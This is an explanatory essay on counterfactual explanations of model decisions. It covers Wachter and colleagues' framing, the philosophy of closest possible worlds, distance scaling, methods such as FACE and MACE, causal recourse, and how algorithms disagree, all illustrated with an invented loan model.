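# Counterfactual Explanations of Model Decisions: Why There Are Many and How They Can Mislead

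## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation states that a model would have decided differently if particular inputs had been different in a specified way. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to sort applications, and applicants whom a model rejects usually want to know why. A bank might tell a rejected applicant, "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan." The applicant learns something about how the model treated their case, but nothing about how the model works inside.

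*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into the debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), it has since become the standard way in machine learning to help the people affected understand such decisions. The provider of an explanation is whoever generates it and chooses which one to give, often the organisation that runs the model. The recipient may be the person the decision is about, an auditor, or an official who oversees the system.

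### A model and its decision boundary

A decision model takes a list of facts about a case, called input features, and returns a decision. Many models compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals.

Take an invented bank whose loan model has four inputs. The score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, plus twice the number of years in her current job, minus her debt in thousands of pounds, plus 10 if she lives in a postcode that the bank favours. The bank lends at a score of 44 or more. One applicant's case looks like this:

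| Input | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | 40 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 6 |
| Debt | £12,000 | −12 |
| Favoured postcode | no | 0 |
| Score | | 34 |

She is ten points short, so the bank refuses her. It can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £50,000, because 50 + 6 − 12 = 44, which is just enough. A changed input is a valid counterfactual if the model gives the other decision for it, as it does here when income is 50 and everything else stays the same.

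Anyone can read this formula, so the explanation adds little, but real models are rarely this easy to read. Even a small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades had 941 weights, and nobody can understand a decision by reading through them. The provider can still change an input, run the network again and see the new output.

### The form of the statement

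Wachter and colleagues divide a counterfactual explanation into two parts. The first gives the score and the values of certain variables that led the model to return it. The second gives other values for those variables and the score the model would have returned if "all other variables had remained constant". In their example, a bank refuses an applicant whose annual income is £30,000 but would have made an offer at £45,000.

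Wachter and colleagues took the form of counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues loosen this condition. If someone believes p, and would not believe p if some other fact q were false, then q explains her belief, whether or not q has anything to do with p in reality. In their example, a person trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but is not evidence of trustworthiness.

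The same limit applies to the loan. "With £50,000 you would have got it" is a claim about the bank's model. It can be true even if the model predicts repayment poorly, and it gives no information about whether this applicant would repay at either income.

### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers call a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" a counterfactual conditional, and it is hard to say what makes one true. Nelson Goodman explained the difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen in the room, among many other things. But we cannot hold all the other actual facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light.

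The most popular answer among philosophers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces chiefly to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. The counterfactual is true if, among the worlds where A holds, C holds in all those closest to the actual world. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, calls this the received view and adds that closeness is usually thought to depend on how different respects of similarity are weighted. Which respects count depends on the conversation. In Quine's example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War, we might say he would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his brutality, or catapults if we are discussing his weapons.

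Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about whether there is always exactly one closest world, and part of their dispute concerns ties. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Lewis thought it was neither true that Bizet would have been Italian nor true that Verdi would have been French, since the two kinds of world are equally close. Stalnaker replied that "similar" is vague, and that every way of making it precise makes one of the two statements true, though it is indeterminate which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* includes an argument for Stalnaker's side that uses a fair coin nobody ever flips. Most people put the chance that it would have landed heads if flipped at 50%, and presumably the same for tails. Since the two exclude each other, their chances add up to 100%, which leaves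 no chance that neither is true.

The other part of the dispute is whether there must be a closest world. Lewis drew a line one inch long and asked how long it would be if it were longer than an inch. For any such length, there is a shorter one that still exceeds an inch, so there is always a closer world. Stalnaker answered that in most contexts tiny differences do not count towards similarity; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* suggests a millimetre as the likely cut-off for the line. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger raised a harder objection to Lewis's account. On that account, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than an inch and a half, shorter than an inch and a third, and so on. Together, these claims seem to imply that a line longer than an inch would be no longer than an inch.

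For a model with recorded inputs, the second worry mostly goes away. The invented bank lends at 44 or more, so exactly £50,000 is the smallest income that is enough. If the rule were "more than 44", any sufficient income could be lowered slightly and still be enough, so there would be no smallest one. But a bank records income in whole pounds, so the answer would be £50,001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, there is always a closest world when there are only finitely many. Two changed inputs can still be equally far from the actual one, and then closeness alone doesn't determine which one the recipient is told about.

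Closeness also has a different role in machine learning. For Lewis and Stalnaker, it helps determine whether a counterfactual is true. Take "if you had earned more, you would have got the loan". In the closest worlds where the applicant earns more, she earns only a pound more and the bank still refuses her, so on their analysis the sentence is false unless the context rules out such small differences. The statement of Wachter and colleagues gives a value for every variable, using new values for those that change and actual values for the rest, so running the model on that single input is enough to check whether it is true. Closeness is then used to choose among true statements. Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual ideal if it changes the values as little as possible, which makes it the nearest counterfactual under some distance function, a rule that combines changes in several inputs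 into one number.

They did not say which distance function is right, and noted that philosophers have long argued over such measures without agreeing. They also thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. A provider who switches to another distance function may therefore get a different explanation that is just as true.

### Understanding, contestation, recourse

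Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand why she got a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better one next time. They argued that a counterfactual can do all of this without anyone looking inside the model.

The refused applicant learns only that her income made a difference, given everything else about her, and not whether the bank should be using this model at all. Huang and Grote treat that as a separate matter, which they call justification. It concerns how reliable and fair the model is over everyone it is used on, and establishing it takes statistical expertise that ordinary applicants do not have.

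Contesting a decision means demanding that it be reviewed or revoked. Wachter and colleagues point out that European law lets people correct wrong data about themselves, but does not oblige an organisation to tell them which data affected the decision. If the organisation holds a lot of data, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items. Given a counterfactual about income, she can go straight to her income record, and if the figure is wrong, she has grounds to contest the decision.

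Huang and Grote are less hopeful. They imagine Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She will discover the mistake if the bank happens to give her a counterfactual about that ratio. But such errors are more or less random, so nothing ensures that the explanation she gets will involve the faulty entry. Showing applicants their records and asking them to confirm each entry would catch every such error. This seems right for mistakes in the data, where a counterfactual shortens the search only if it involves the faulty entry. Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is that the model used something it should not have used, such as race, because the model's dependence on it is itself the evidence.

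Recourse consists of the changes a person can make to get a better decision next time. The condition that all other variables remain constant causes trouble here. Suppose the refused applicant finds a job that pays £50,000 and applies again. Her years in the job fall from 3 to 0 because she is in her first year there, and her score is 50 + 0 − 12 = 38. The bank refuses her again, although what it told her was true. Wachter and colleagues saw the problem and mentioned a rise in income that comes from a change of career. They suggested working out changes to several variables together, and noted that the advice holds only if the model stays much the same or the organisation freezes it for that person. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, whose objection Huang and Grote report, go further. They object that a counterfactual specifies what would have to be different but not how to bring it about,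 so they would base recourse on a causal model of how one change produces others.

Contestation and recourse also require different facts. A person seeking recourse assumes the decision was made properly and wants to know what she can change. A person contesting a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may have reasons not to help her find it. The features that would give her grounds to contest, such as race, gender or age, tend to be ones she cannot change. Huang and Grote conclude that no one should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

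### True, and still partial

The refused applicant's score is a sum, so her ten-point shortfall comes from her income, years in the job, debt and postcode together, and from where the bank set its threshold. "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan" is true for her because the other three inputs stay the same, though the statement mentions none of them. It does not set an income requirement for other applicants. Someone who earns £50,000, has also been three years in the job and owes £20,000 scores 36, and the bank refuses him.

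Explanations in ordinary life are partial too. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) distinguish scientific explanations, which aim for a full causal account, from everyday ones, which explain a particular event. A counterfactual explanation is contrastive, because it addresses why this outcome occurred and not that one, and selective, because it picks out a few causes from many. They read research in philosophy and the social sciences as suggesting that a good answer to a why-question has both features.

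They contrast this with the dominant approach at the time, in which researchers fit a simple model to the complicated one and offer the simple one as the explanation. Such an approximation can be wrong about the original model outside the region where it fits. A valid counterfactual cannot be wrong in this way because it reports the original model's actual output. When it misleads, it is because the provider left something out.

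### Two uses of "Rashomon"

Writers on the subject often use the word "Rashomon" for this abundance of true explanations, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give incompatible accounts of one killing. The word has two technical uses, and Huang and Grote cite a source for each when they introduce what they call the Rashomon problem.

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name in 2001 for the fact that very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. A group of such models is now called a Rashomon set. The analysts at the invented bank might have found another formula, without the postcode term, that predicted repayment just as accurately. They would then have had to choose between two formulas that differ on which facts about a borrower matter.

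Christoph Molnar, who wrote a widely used textbook on interpretable machine learning, applied the name "Rashomon effect" to counterfactuals. In this sense, it means that a single decision by one model has many valid counterfactuals. This is the sense that concerns a provider of explanations, and the one Huang and Grote use. The likeness to the film is looser here, since the film's witnesses contradict one another, while the counterfactuals are all true of the same model at once.

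An applicant can face both. If the bank replaces its formula with another from the same Rashomon set, an income of £50,000 may no longer be enough, even though nothing about her has changed and the new formula predicts no better than the old.

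## Computing the nearest counterfactual

The applicant whom the invented bank refused is ten points short, and any one of four changes would make up the difference. She could earn £50,000 instead of £40,000, have eight years in her job instead of three, owe £2,000 instead of £12,000, or live in a favoured postcode. All four are valid counterfactuals. To find the nearest, the provider has to decide what score to aim for, how to measure distance, which inputs may change, how realistic the changed input must be, and how to search.

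### The objective

Developers train most models by adjusting the weights until the errors on known cases are as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues reuse this machinery. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the changed input x′ that makes this sum smallest:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the score the provider wants, x is the actual input and d is the distance function. The squared term penalizes missing the wanted score, and the distance term penalizes moving away from the actual input. The parameter λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second.

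If λ is too low, the result is close to the actual case but not valid. Suppose the bank considers only income and counts a rise of £10,000 as a distance of 1. For a rise of t thousand pounds, the sum is λ(t − 10)² + t/10, which is smallest at t = 10 − 0.05/λ. This gives an income of £45,000 when λ is 0.01, £49,500 when it is 0.1 and £49,950 when it is 1, and the bank refuses her at all three. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the wanted one. In this example the income stays below the threshold however high λ is, so the provider should run the model on the finished counterfactual to check it, or aim a little above the threshold from the start.

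In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) write the problem without λ. They minimise the distance only over inputs for which the model gives the other decision, so any solution is valid by definition. But a yes-or-no decision has no slope for a step-by-step search to follow, whereas the squared miss shrinks gradually as a candidate improves.

The provider also has to choose the wanted score, which can be the threshold itself or something higher. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue against using the threshold in *FACE*, because models tend to be less reliable close to the decision boundary, especially where there is little data. Someone who makes just enough changes to get a loan may then be at high risk of defaulting on it. Their method lets the provider set a minimum confidence for the new decision. If the invented bank asked for 49 points instead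 of 44, it would tell the applicant that she needed £55,000. That may be sensible advice for her next application, but it is wrong as an explanation of the refusal, since £50,000 would have been enough.

### The distance function

Two common ways to combine changes in several inputs are Manhattan distance, which is the sum of their sizes, and Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, like the straight-line distance between two points on a map. If we ignore the postcode and measure income and debt in thousands of pounds, the applicant's nearest counterfactual under Manhattan distance is five more years in her job, because a year adds two points and £1,000 adds only one. Under Euclidean distance, it is £1,667 more income, three years and four months more in the job, and £1,667 less debt. The Euclidean distance of this combination is 4.1, compared with 5 for the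 five years alone.

Euclidean distance squares each change, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total, and the nearest counterfactual usually spreads the change over all the inputs. Manhattan distance tends to give sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few inputs. Wachter and colleagues used it for a network that predicts diabetes risk, and got counterfactuals that changed only one or two blood values. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it makes one input account for the whole change in the score. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that not everyone agrees that fewer changes are better.

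Either way, the result depends on the units. A £10,000 rise in income is a change of 10 if income is measured in thousands of pounds, but 10,000 if it is measured in pounds. The usual remedy is to divide each change by a measure of how much that input varies among the people in the data. This can be the standard deviation, which uses squared distances from the mean, or the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the median.

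Suppose the median absolute deviations in the bank's records are 10 for income, 2 for years in the job, 5 for debt and 0 for postcode, and the standard deviations are 20, 4, 40 and 0.46. The four single changes then have these distances:

| Change | Raw units | Divided by median absolute deviation | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up £10,000 | 10 | **1.0** | 0.50 |
| Five more years in job | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
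| Debt down £10,000 | 10 | 2.0 | **0.25** |
| Favoured postcode | **1** | undefined | 2.17 |

The nearest change is to the postcode if distance is measured in raw units, to income if each feature is scaled by its median absolute deviation, and to debt if each is scaled by its standard deviation. If the bank keeps raw units but doesn't let the postcode change, the nearest change is to years in the job. So for the same applicant and the same model, each of the four changes is the nearest under some defensible-looking choice.

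Changing debt adds so little to the distance in the last column because a few applicants owe enormous sums. Half of all applicants are within £5,000 of the median debt, but squaring lets the few extreme debts dominate the standard deviation, which makes a £10,000 cut look small. Such outliers hardly affect the median absolute deviation, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues combined it with Manhattan distance.

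Dividing by the median distance from the median fails for the postcode, however. A standard deviation of 0.46 means that about 30% of applicants live in a favoured postcode. Most applicants don't, so the median distance from the median is 0, and the provider can't divide by 0. This happens with any yes-or-no input for which one answer is more common than the other. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by dividing each numerical change by the input's whole range in the data and counting any change of category as 1. A new postcode then counts as much as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest. The range is even more sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation, since a single millionaire applicant would make every ordinary pay rise look tiny.

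Wachter and colleagues ran into the scaling problem with real records. Their network for law students predicts the first-year average from race, the grade average before law school and the entrance exam score, and a prediction of 0 is average. They asked what would have to change for each student's prediction to be 0:

| Prediction | Actual exam, grade average | Nearest under plain Euclidean distance | Nearest after dividing by standard deviations |
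|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 30.5, 3.3 | 31.2, 4.4 | 33.0, 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 36, 3.9 | 38.2, 1.2 | 32.3, 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 36, 2.6 | 35.4, 1.8 | 34.1, 2.6 |
| 0.11 | 36, 2.7 | 35.4, 1.8 | 34.0, 2.7 |

Plain distance gives the student in the first row a grade average of 4.4, which the student could not have had because American averages normally stop at 4.0. This counterfactual is still nearer in raw units, at about 1.3 against 2.5 for the scaled one, because the unscaled formula treats a grade point and an exam point alike. The second student's plain counterfactual is also odd, because it raises the exam score but lowers the grade average from 3.9 to 1.2. After scaling, the grade averages barely move and almost all of the change is in the exam scores.

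Scaling does not settle how hard a change is to make. A distance is also the same in both directions, although Karimi and colleagues note in the survey that spending money is easier than saving it. They also describe measures by Ustun and colleagues that use a person's rank in the population, on the argument that moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of school grades is easier than moving from the 90th to the 95th. The plain difference in percentiles is five for both moves, so a provider who accepts the argument also has to weight moves near the top more heavily. Karimi and colleagues quote a remark that the law gives no formal guidance on the proper metric, and they conclude that technical work alone cannot produce one.

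### Which inputs may change

Without constraints, a search may change any input the model uses, including those that nobody can alter. The survey by Karimi and colleagues sorts inputs into those a person can act on, such as a bank balance, those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. Some inputs, such as age, can change in only one direction. Others can change only under certain conditions. In one of the survey's examples, a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

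Karimi and colleagues measured how much this matters in their 2019 paper. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on census records known as the Adult dataset. They then computed the nearest counterfactual for 500 people whom the model had turned down, under three distance functions that all use range scaling:

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual changes age | Nearest counterfactual lowers age | Average extra distance if age may not change |
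|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | 13.2% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Sum of changes | 20.4% | 7.4% | 100.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The last column covers only the people whose nearest counterfactual changed their age. When distance was measured as the sum of changes, it doubled for these people if their age had to stay the same. Karimi and colleagues take the results as a sign that the model depends strongly on age, which would often be unfair. The doubling supports this reading, since it means these people had no equally close counterfactual that kept their age the same. The shares in the first two columns are weaker evidence, because they vary so much for the same model. When only the largest change counts, every other input can change by up to that amount without increasing the distance, so age will often change too.

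Whether to freeze such inputs depends on what the explanation is for. In a later version of their law-school example, with five other students, Wachter and colleagues used Manhattan distance and median absolute deviations. For both black students, the nearest counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score. One of them, whose exam score was 28.0, would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. A student cannot act on a change of race. But if Wachter and colleagues had frozen race, the explanation would have given a higher exam score and left out the network's use of race, which a student would need to know about to contest the prediction. A provider can compute both versions, but it has to say which inputs it froze, because the recipient cannot tell from the explanation itself.

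Race also caused a technical problem. The records code it as 0 or 1, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and gave the student in the first row of the law-school table a race of −0.65. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the nearer result. This works for one yes-or-no input, but ten such inputs would require 1,024 searches, one for each combination.

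### Changes that bring other changes

The objective treats every input as if it could change alone. As the first section explained, when the applicant finds a new job at £50,000, her three years in the old one no longer count, and the bank refuses her again. A causal model accounts for such links with a set of equations that specify how a change in one input affects the others. The provider searches for an action instead of a changed input, uses the equations to work out the action's effects, and runs the decision model on the result. It then picks the action that leads to approval with the least effort.

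If changing jobs sets the applicant's years to 0, she needs £56,000 in the new job, because 56 + 0 − 12 = 44. If she instead gets a raise in her current job and pays off £250 of debt for every extra £1,000 she earns, she needs only £48,000, because 48 + 6 − 10 = 44. The ordinary nearest counterfactual is £50,000 in both cases, which is too little if she changes jobs and more than she needs if she gets the raise.

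Karimi and colleagues argue in their survey that a provider who wants to give recourse should look for the action that takes the least effort, even if it doesn't lead to the nearest counterfactual. They explain that most researchers don't do this because it requires equations for how jobs, pay and debt affect each other. These equations can't be worked out from records alone, however many there are, so someone who understands those effects has to supply them.

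Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They thought accurate ones were too hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. They also argued that people contesting a decision don't need them, because a mistake in one entry does not spread to the others. If a clerk typed the applicant's income as £40,000 when it was £50,000, correcting it doesn't change her other entries, and the bank should have approved her. Treating inputs as independent is therefore right for finding errors in the data, but it often leads to bad advice about what to do next.

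### Staying close to real cases

The nearest valid input may be one that no real person could have. Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier put a picture in an entirely different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that such an altered picture is also a counterfactual. They suggest that it appears because the search has moved just outside the space of real images, and they consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original input.

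The weakest requirement is that each value lies within the range seen in the data, which Wachter and colleagues imposed on their diabetes model. But this allows a 20-year-old with 19 years in the same job, because age and years are checked separately. A stricter requirement is that the combination of values lies where the data contains many similar records. An even stricter one is that the input belongs to an actual person in the data.

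*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes guiding the search by prototypes, or typical cases. This adds to the objective a term that grows as the candidate moves away from the bulk of the data, so the search gives up some nearness to the original case for realism.

A counterfactual can be realistic without being feasible. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa for a conference. Similar students from other countries do get visas, so a counterfactual with another birthplace is realistic, but he cannot change where he was born. Poyiadzi and colleagues raise the same problem in less obvious cases, such as a bank telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary. Some people who share his other characteristics may earn twice as much, but he would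 probably have to gain skills first.

Their method, FACE (short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), therefore looks for a route as well as a destination. It works on the records of past cases:

1. Connect every two records that are close to each other, leaving out impossible transitions such as a lower age.
2. Give each connection a length, which is the distance between the two records multiplied by a weight that is large where data is sparse. Poyiadzi and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the density at the midpoint.
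3. Mark as possible targets the records for which the model gives the wanted decision with enough confidence and which lie in a dense enough region.
4. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the target with the shortest route from the person's own record.

Because of the logarithm, a longer path through a dense region can have a smaller weighted length than a short jump through a sparse one. The weight is about 0.69 at a density of 0.5 and about 3.0 at a density of 0.05. A single jump of length 1 through the sparse region therefore has a weighted length of 3.0, while three steps of 0.5 each through the dense region add up to only 1.04. FACE would return the record at the end of the three steps, even though it is 1.5 times as far away. The person gets the record of somebody who received the other decision, along with the chain of records leading to it.

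The midpoint is only an approximation, since a long connection can have a dense midpoint and still cross an empty region. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the exact quantity, which sums the weighted length over every tiny stretch of the path. Computation is another limit. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used a version of FACE that needed a table of all pairs of records, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 records, so the experiments could use only a fraction of the data. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that such sampling makes the counterfactuals less accurate.

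FACE may also find no counterfactual if the provider sets strict thresholds. In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict thresholds and relaxed them until a counterfactual appeared. Relaxing them further produced bad counterfactuals. They tested the method on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight by way of other zeros. Neither experiment involved people trying to follow a path. A path also doesn't show that one person can follow it, because the records along it usually belong to different people. A bank may have applicants earning £43,000 and £46,000 even if no one has moved from one income to the other.

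### The search

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by gradient descent. They started from a random input, computed how the objective would change if each value moved slightly, took a small step in the direction that lowered it most, and repeated this until no small step helped. They used Adam, an algorithm commonly used to train neural networks, and found that any method able to train the model worked about equally well. Slack and colleagues call methods that improve a candidate this way hill-climbing. Such methods include prototype-guided search and DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals at once.

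A hill-climbing search can stop too early. If a model approves applicants in two separate regions, a search that begins near the farther one may end there, because every small step back makes the objective worse. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other stopping points can serve as a diverse set of counterfactuals. Restarts make it less likely that the search misses the nearest counterfactual, but they don't prove that it has found it, and Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to exploit this weakness. Gradient search also needs a model whose score changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees, because their output jumps from one value to another and has zero slope almost everywhere.

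Karimi and colleagues built an exact alternative, MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations), which turns the model into a logical formula. For a decision tree, each route from the top to a final decision becomes a statement such as "income is over £45,000, debt is under £10,000, and the answer is yes". For a neural network, the formula includes the arithmetic of each neuron. A second formula limits the distance, and a third can hold frozen inputs and other constraints. A program called a satisfiability solver then either finds an input that satisfies all the formulas or proves that none exists.

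The solver can only determine whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, so MACE closes in on the nearest one by repeated halving. With distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it first tries 0.5. If the solver finds a counterfactual, MACE tries 0.25, and if the solver proves there is none, it tries 0.75. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.001, and seventeen to less than 0.00001. MACE then returns a valid counterfactual and a distance within which it has proved that none exists. Karimi and colleagues warn that such precision may produce an explanation in which a few dollars in an account decide a loan, which a recipient may not trust. They see this as a fault in the model that its developers would want to know about.

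Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with methods for particular kinds of model and with a simple look-up of the nearest person in the data who got the other decision. Averaged over the comparisons, MACE's counterfactuals were 70.2% closer on the Adult data, 75.4% closer on credit records and 21.1% closer on COMPAS, a set of records for bail decisions. On COMPAS, they were only 1% to 8% closer than the look-up's, probably because the records have just five inputs and the 5,278 people cover most of the combinations. The look-up took at most eight seconds on average and always returns a real person's record, so it may be good enough for a model with few inputs. The comparison did not include gradient search, so the results do not show how far from the nearest counterfactual that method usually stops.

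Finding an exact answer can take a long time. On an ordinary processor, MACE took at most about 25 seconds on average for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the invented bank does, and up to 108 seconds for random forests. For a neural network with only two layers of ten neurons, the paper's text gives a range of one minute to three hours, but its detailed timings include an average of 44,470 seconds, or more than twelve hours, for one setting on the Adult data. Each neuron in this network either passes its value on or outputs 0, so twenty neurons allow about a million combinations that the solver may have to rule out. Karimi and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and expected specialised ones to be faster.

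The choice of method also depends on what the person computing the counterfactual can see. MACE needs the complete model, gradient search needs the model's slopes, and FACE needs the records and the model's scores for them. A bank has all of these. An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers, and then has to use one of the query-based methods in Karimi and colleagues' survey. Many of these use rules of thumb or genetic algorithms, which combine and alter earlier candidates to produce better ones.

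## Why one decision has many valid counterfactuals

Any one of four single changes would get the invented bank's refused applicant her loan, but combinations of smaller changes would also add the ten points she needs. Another year in her job adds two points, and £1,000 more income or £1,000 less debt adds one. Suppose we count only whole years and whole thousands of pounds, and only improvements that add exactly ten points. If her years in the job stay the same, she can split the ten points between income and debt in 11 ways. With one more year, eight points remain, and she can split them in 9 ways. Two, three, four and five more years leave 7, 5, 3 and 1 ways. That makes 36 valid counterfactuals, and a favoured postcode brings the total to 37.

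The total depends on the units. If the bank counts income and debt in whole pounds, 30,006 combinations add exactly ten points. Not every change has to be an improvement. She would also score 44 with an income of £55,000 and a debt of £17,000, and the number of such pairs is unlimited. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person may have more than one better outcome in mind. The applicant might accept a smaller loan, and that decision would have its own counterfactuals.

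Most of these would teach her very little. If she knows that £50,000 would have been enough, she learns almost nothing from hearing that £49,000 and £1,000 less debt would also have been enough. It is more useful to ignore the amounts and count the sets of features that would have to change.

### Features that can change a decision and features that guarantee it

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, define two kinds of set. One, the contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values while everything else stayed the same. Minimal means that no feature in the set is unnecessary. The refused applicant has four contrastive explanations, each a single feature: income, years in the job, debt, and postcode. Income and debt together are not a fifth, because a change in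 income alone could be enough. Her 37 counterfactuals therefore reduce to these four sets.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For this applicant, the set contains all four features. If we fix her income, years in her job and postcode but not her debt, the debt could still fall far enough for the bank to approve her. Another applicant also scores 34, but he earns £34,000, has been in his job for three years and owes £6,000. Paying off his whole debt would add only six points, too few for approval, so debt is not a contrastive explanation for him. His income, years in his job and postcode guarantee the refusal however much he owes.

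Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that "hit" every contrastive explanation, meaning they share at least one feature with each, and vice versa. To see why, suppose we fix some features but none from a particular contrastive explanation. All the features in that explanation can still change, so the decision can change too. Conversely, if the fixed values don't guarantee the decision, some change to the free features reverses it, so the free features contain a contrastive explanation that the fixed features don't hit.

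Ignatiev and colleagues' own example shows how this result can find explanations that inspection misses. A small decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "read" if the text is short and either the thread is new or the user knows the author, and "skip" otherwise. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, the prediction changes if the length changes, or if thread and author both change, so there are two contrastive explanations. A set that hits both must contain length and either thread or author. From looking at the tree, Ignatiev and colleagues list length and thread as the only abductive explanation. Their theorem also gives length and author, since a short text by a known author gets "read" in either kind of thread.

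To find such sets by computer, Ignatiev and colleagues write the model as a logical formula, much as MACE does. They then add the person's actual values and the claim that the model gives a different decision, which makes the formula contradictory. A minimal group of values whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation, and a minimal group that is enough to cause the contradiction is an abductive one. Raymond Reiter proved the corresponding result for the diagnosis of faulty systems in the 1980s, and programmers have since written many algorithms that list such groups. The method works with a finite list of values, so a feature like income first has to be divided into ranges.

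The lists of explanations can be very long. Suppose a programme admits anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests, and an applicant has passed none. Passing any 10 would get her admitted, so she has 184,756 contrastive explanations, one for each way to choose 10 tests from 20. She also has 167,960 abductive explanations, because any 11 failed tests guarantee rejection. Applicants further from the threshold have more contrastive explanations. Someone who has passed five tests has 3,003, while someone who has passed nine has only 11.

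This example is the worst case for 20 features. Sperner's theorem limits how many sets a collection can have if none of them contains another. The limit is 184,756 for 20 features, 3,432 for the 14 features of the Adult census data, and six for the four features at the invented bank. For each set, there may be many different amounts by which the features could change.

### Ten algorithms, one person

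A provider normally runs one algorithm and gets one or a few counterfactuals. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much the explanation depends on the choice of algorithm. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular data sets and explained 200 decisions by each model with 12 methods, which makes 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are Anchors, which gives if-then rules similar to abductive explanations, and SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to the prediction. For SHAP, they treated the seven highest-scoring features as the explanation.

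In one case from the Adult data, a model predicts that a 26-year-old widow who does repair work for a local government earns less than $50,000 a year. One of the ten algorithms finds no counterfactual for her, and the other nine give very different ones. Two versions of an algorithm called NICE change only her capital gains, from 0 to $8,614. DiCE raises her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. GeCo makes her 17, married, Black and from Hong Kong, while CFproto makes her a 44-year-old self-employed man with a doctorate. Six of the nine counterfactuals change her race or her sex and three change neither, so a provider could avoid mentioning race or sex by choosing a different algorithm.

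To see how general this is, Brughmans and colleagues calculated for each case what share of the features at least one explanation leaves out. They split the ten counterfactual algorithms into six that look for realistic inputs and four that only try to stay close to the original case. These are the averages over the 40 data sets for the random forests:

| Explanations the provider can choose from | Features the provider can leave out |
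|---|---|
| Four algorithms that only stay close | 97.0% |
| Six algorithms that look for realistic inputs | 98.6% |
| All ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6% |
| All ten, plus Anchors and SHAP | 99.9% |

These figures are less dramatic than they look. A counterfactual that changes one feature out of 14 leaves out 93% of them, and a second one that changes only a different feature leaves out the remaining one, which brings the total to 100%. Any group of algorithms that give short and slightly different explanations will therefore score close to the maximum. Scores are lower on data sets with few features. On one with five features, the four algorithms that aim only for closeness leave out 86.8%, although all ten together leave out 97.5%.

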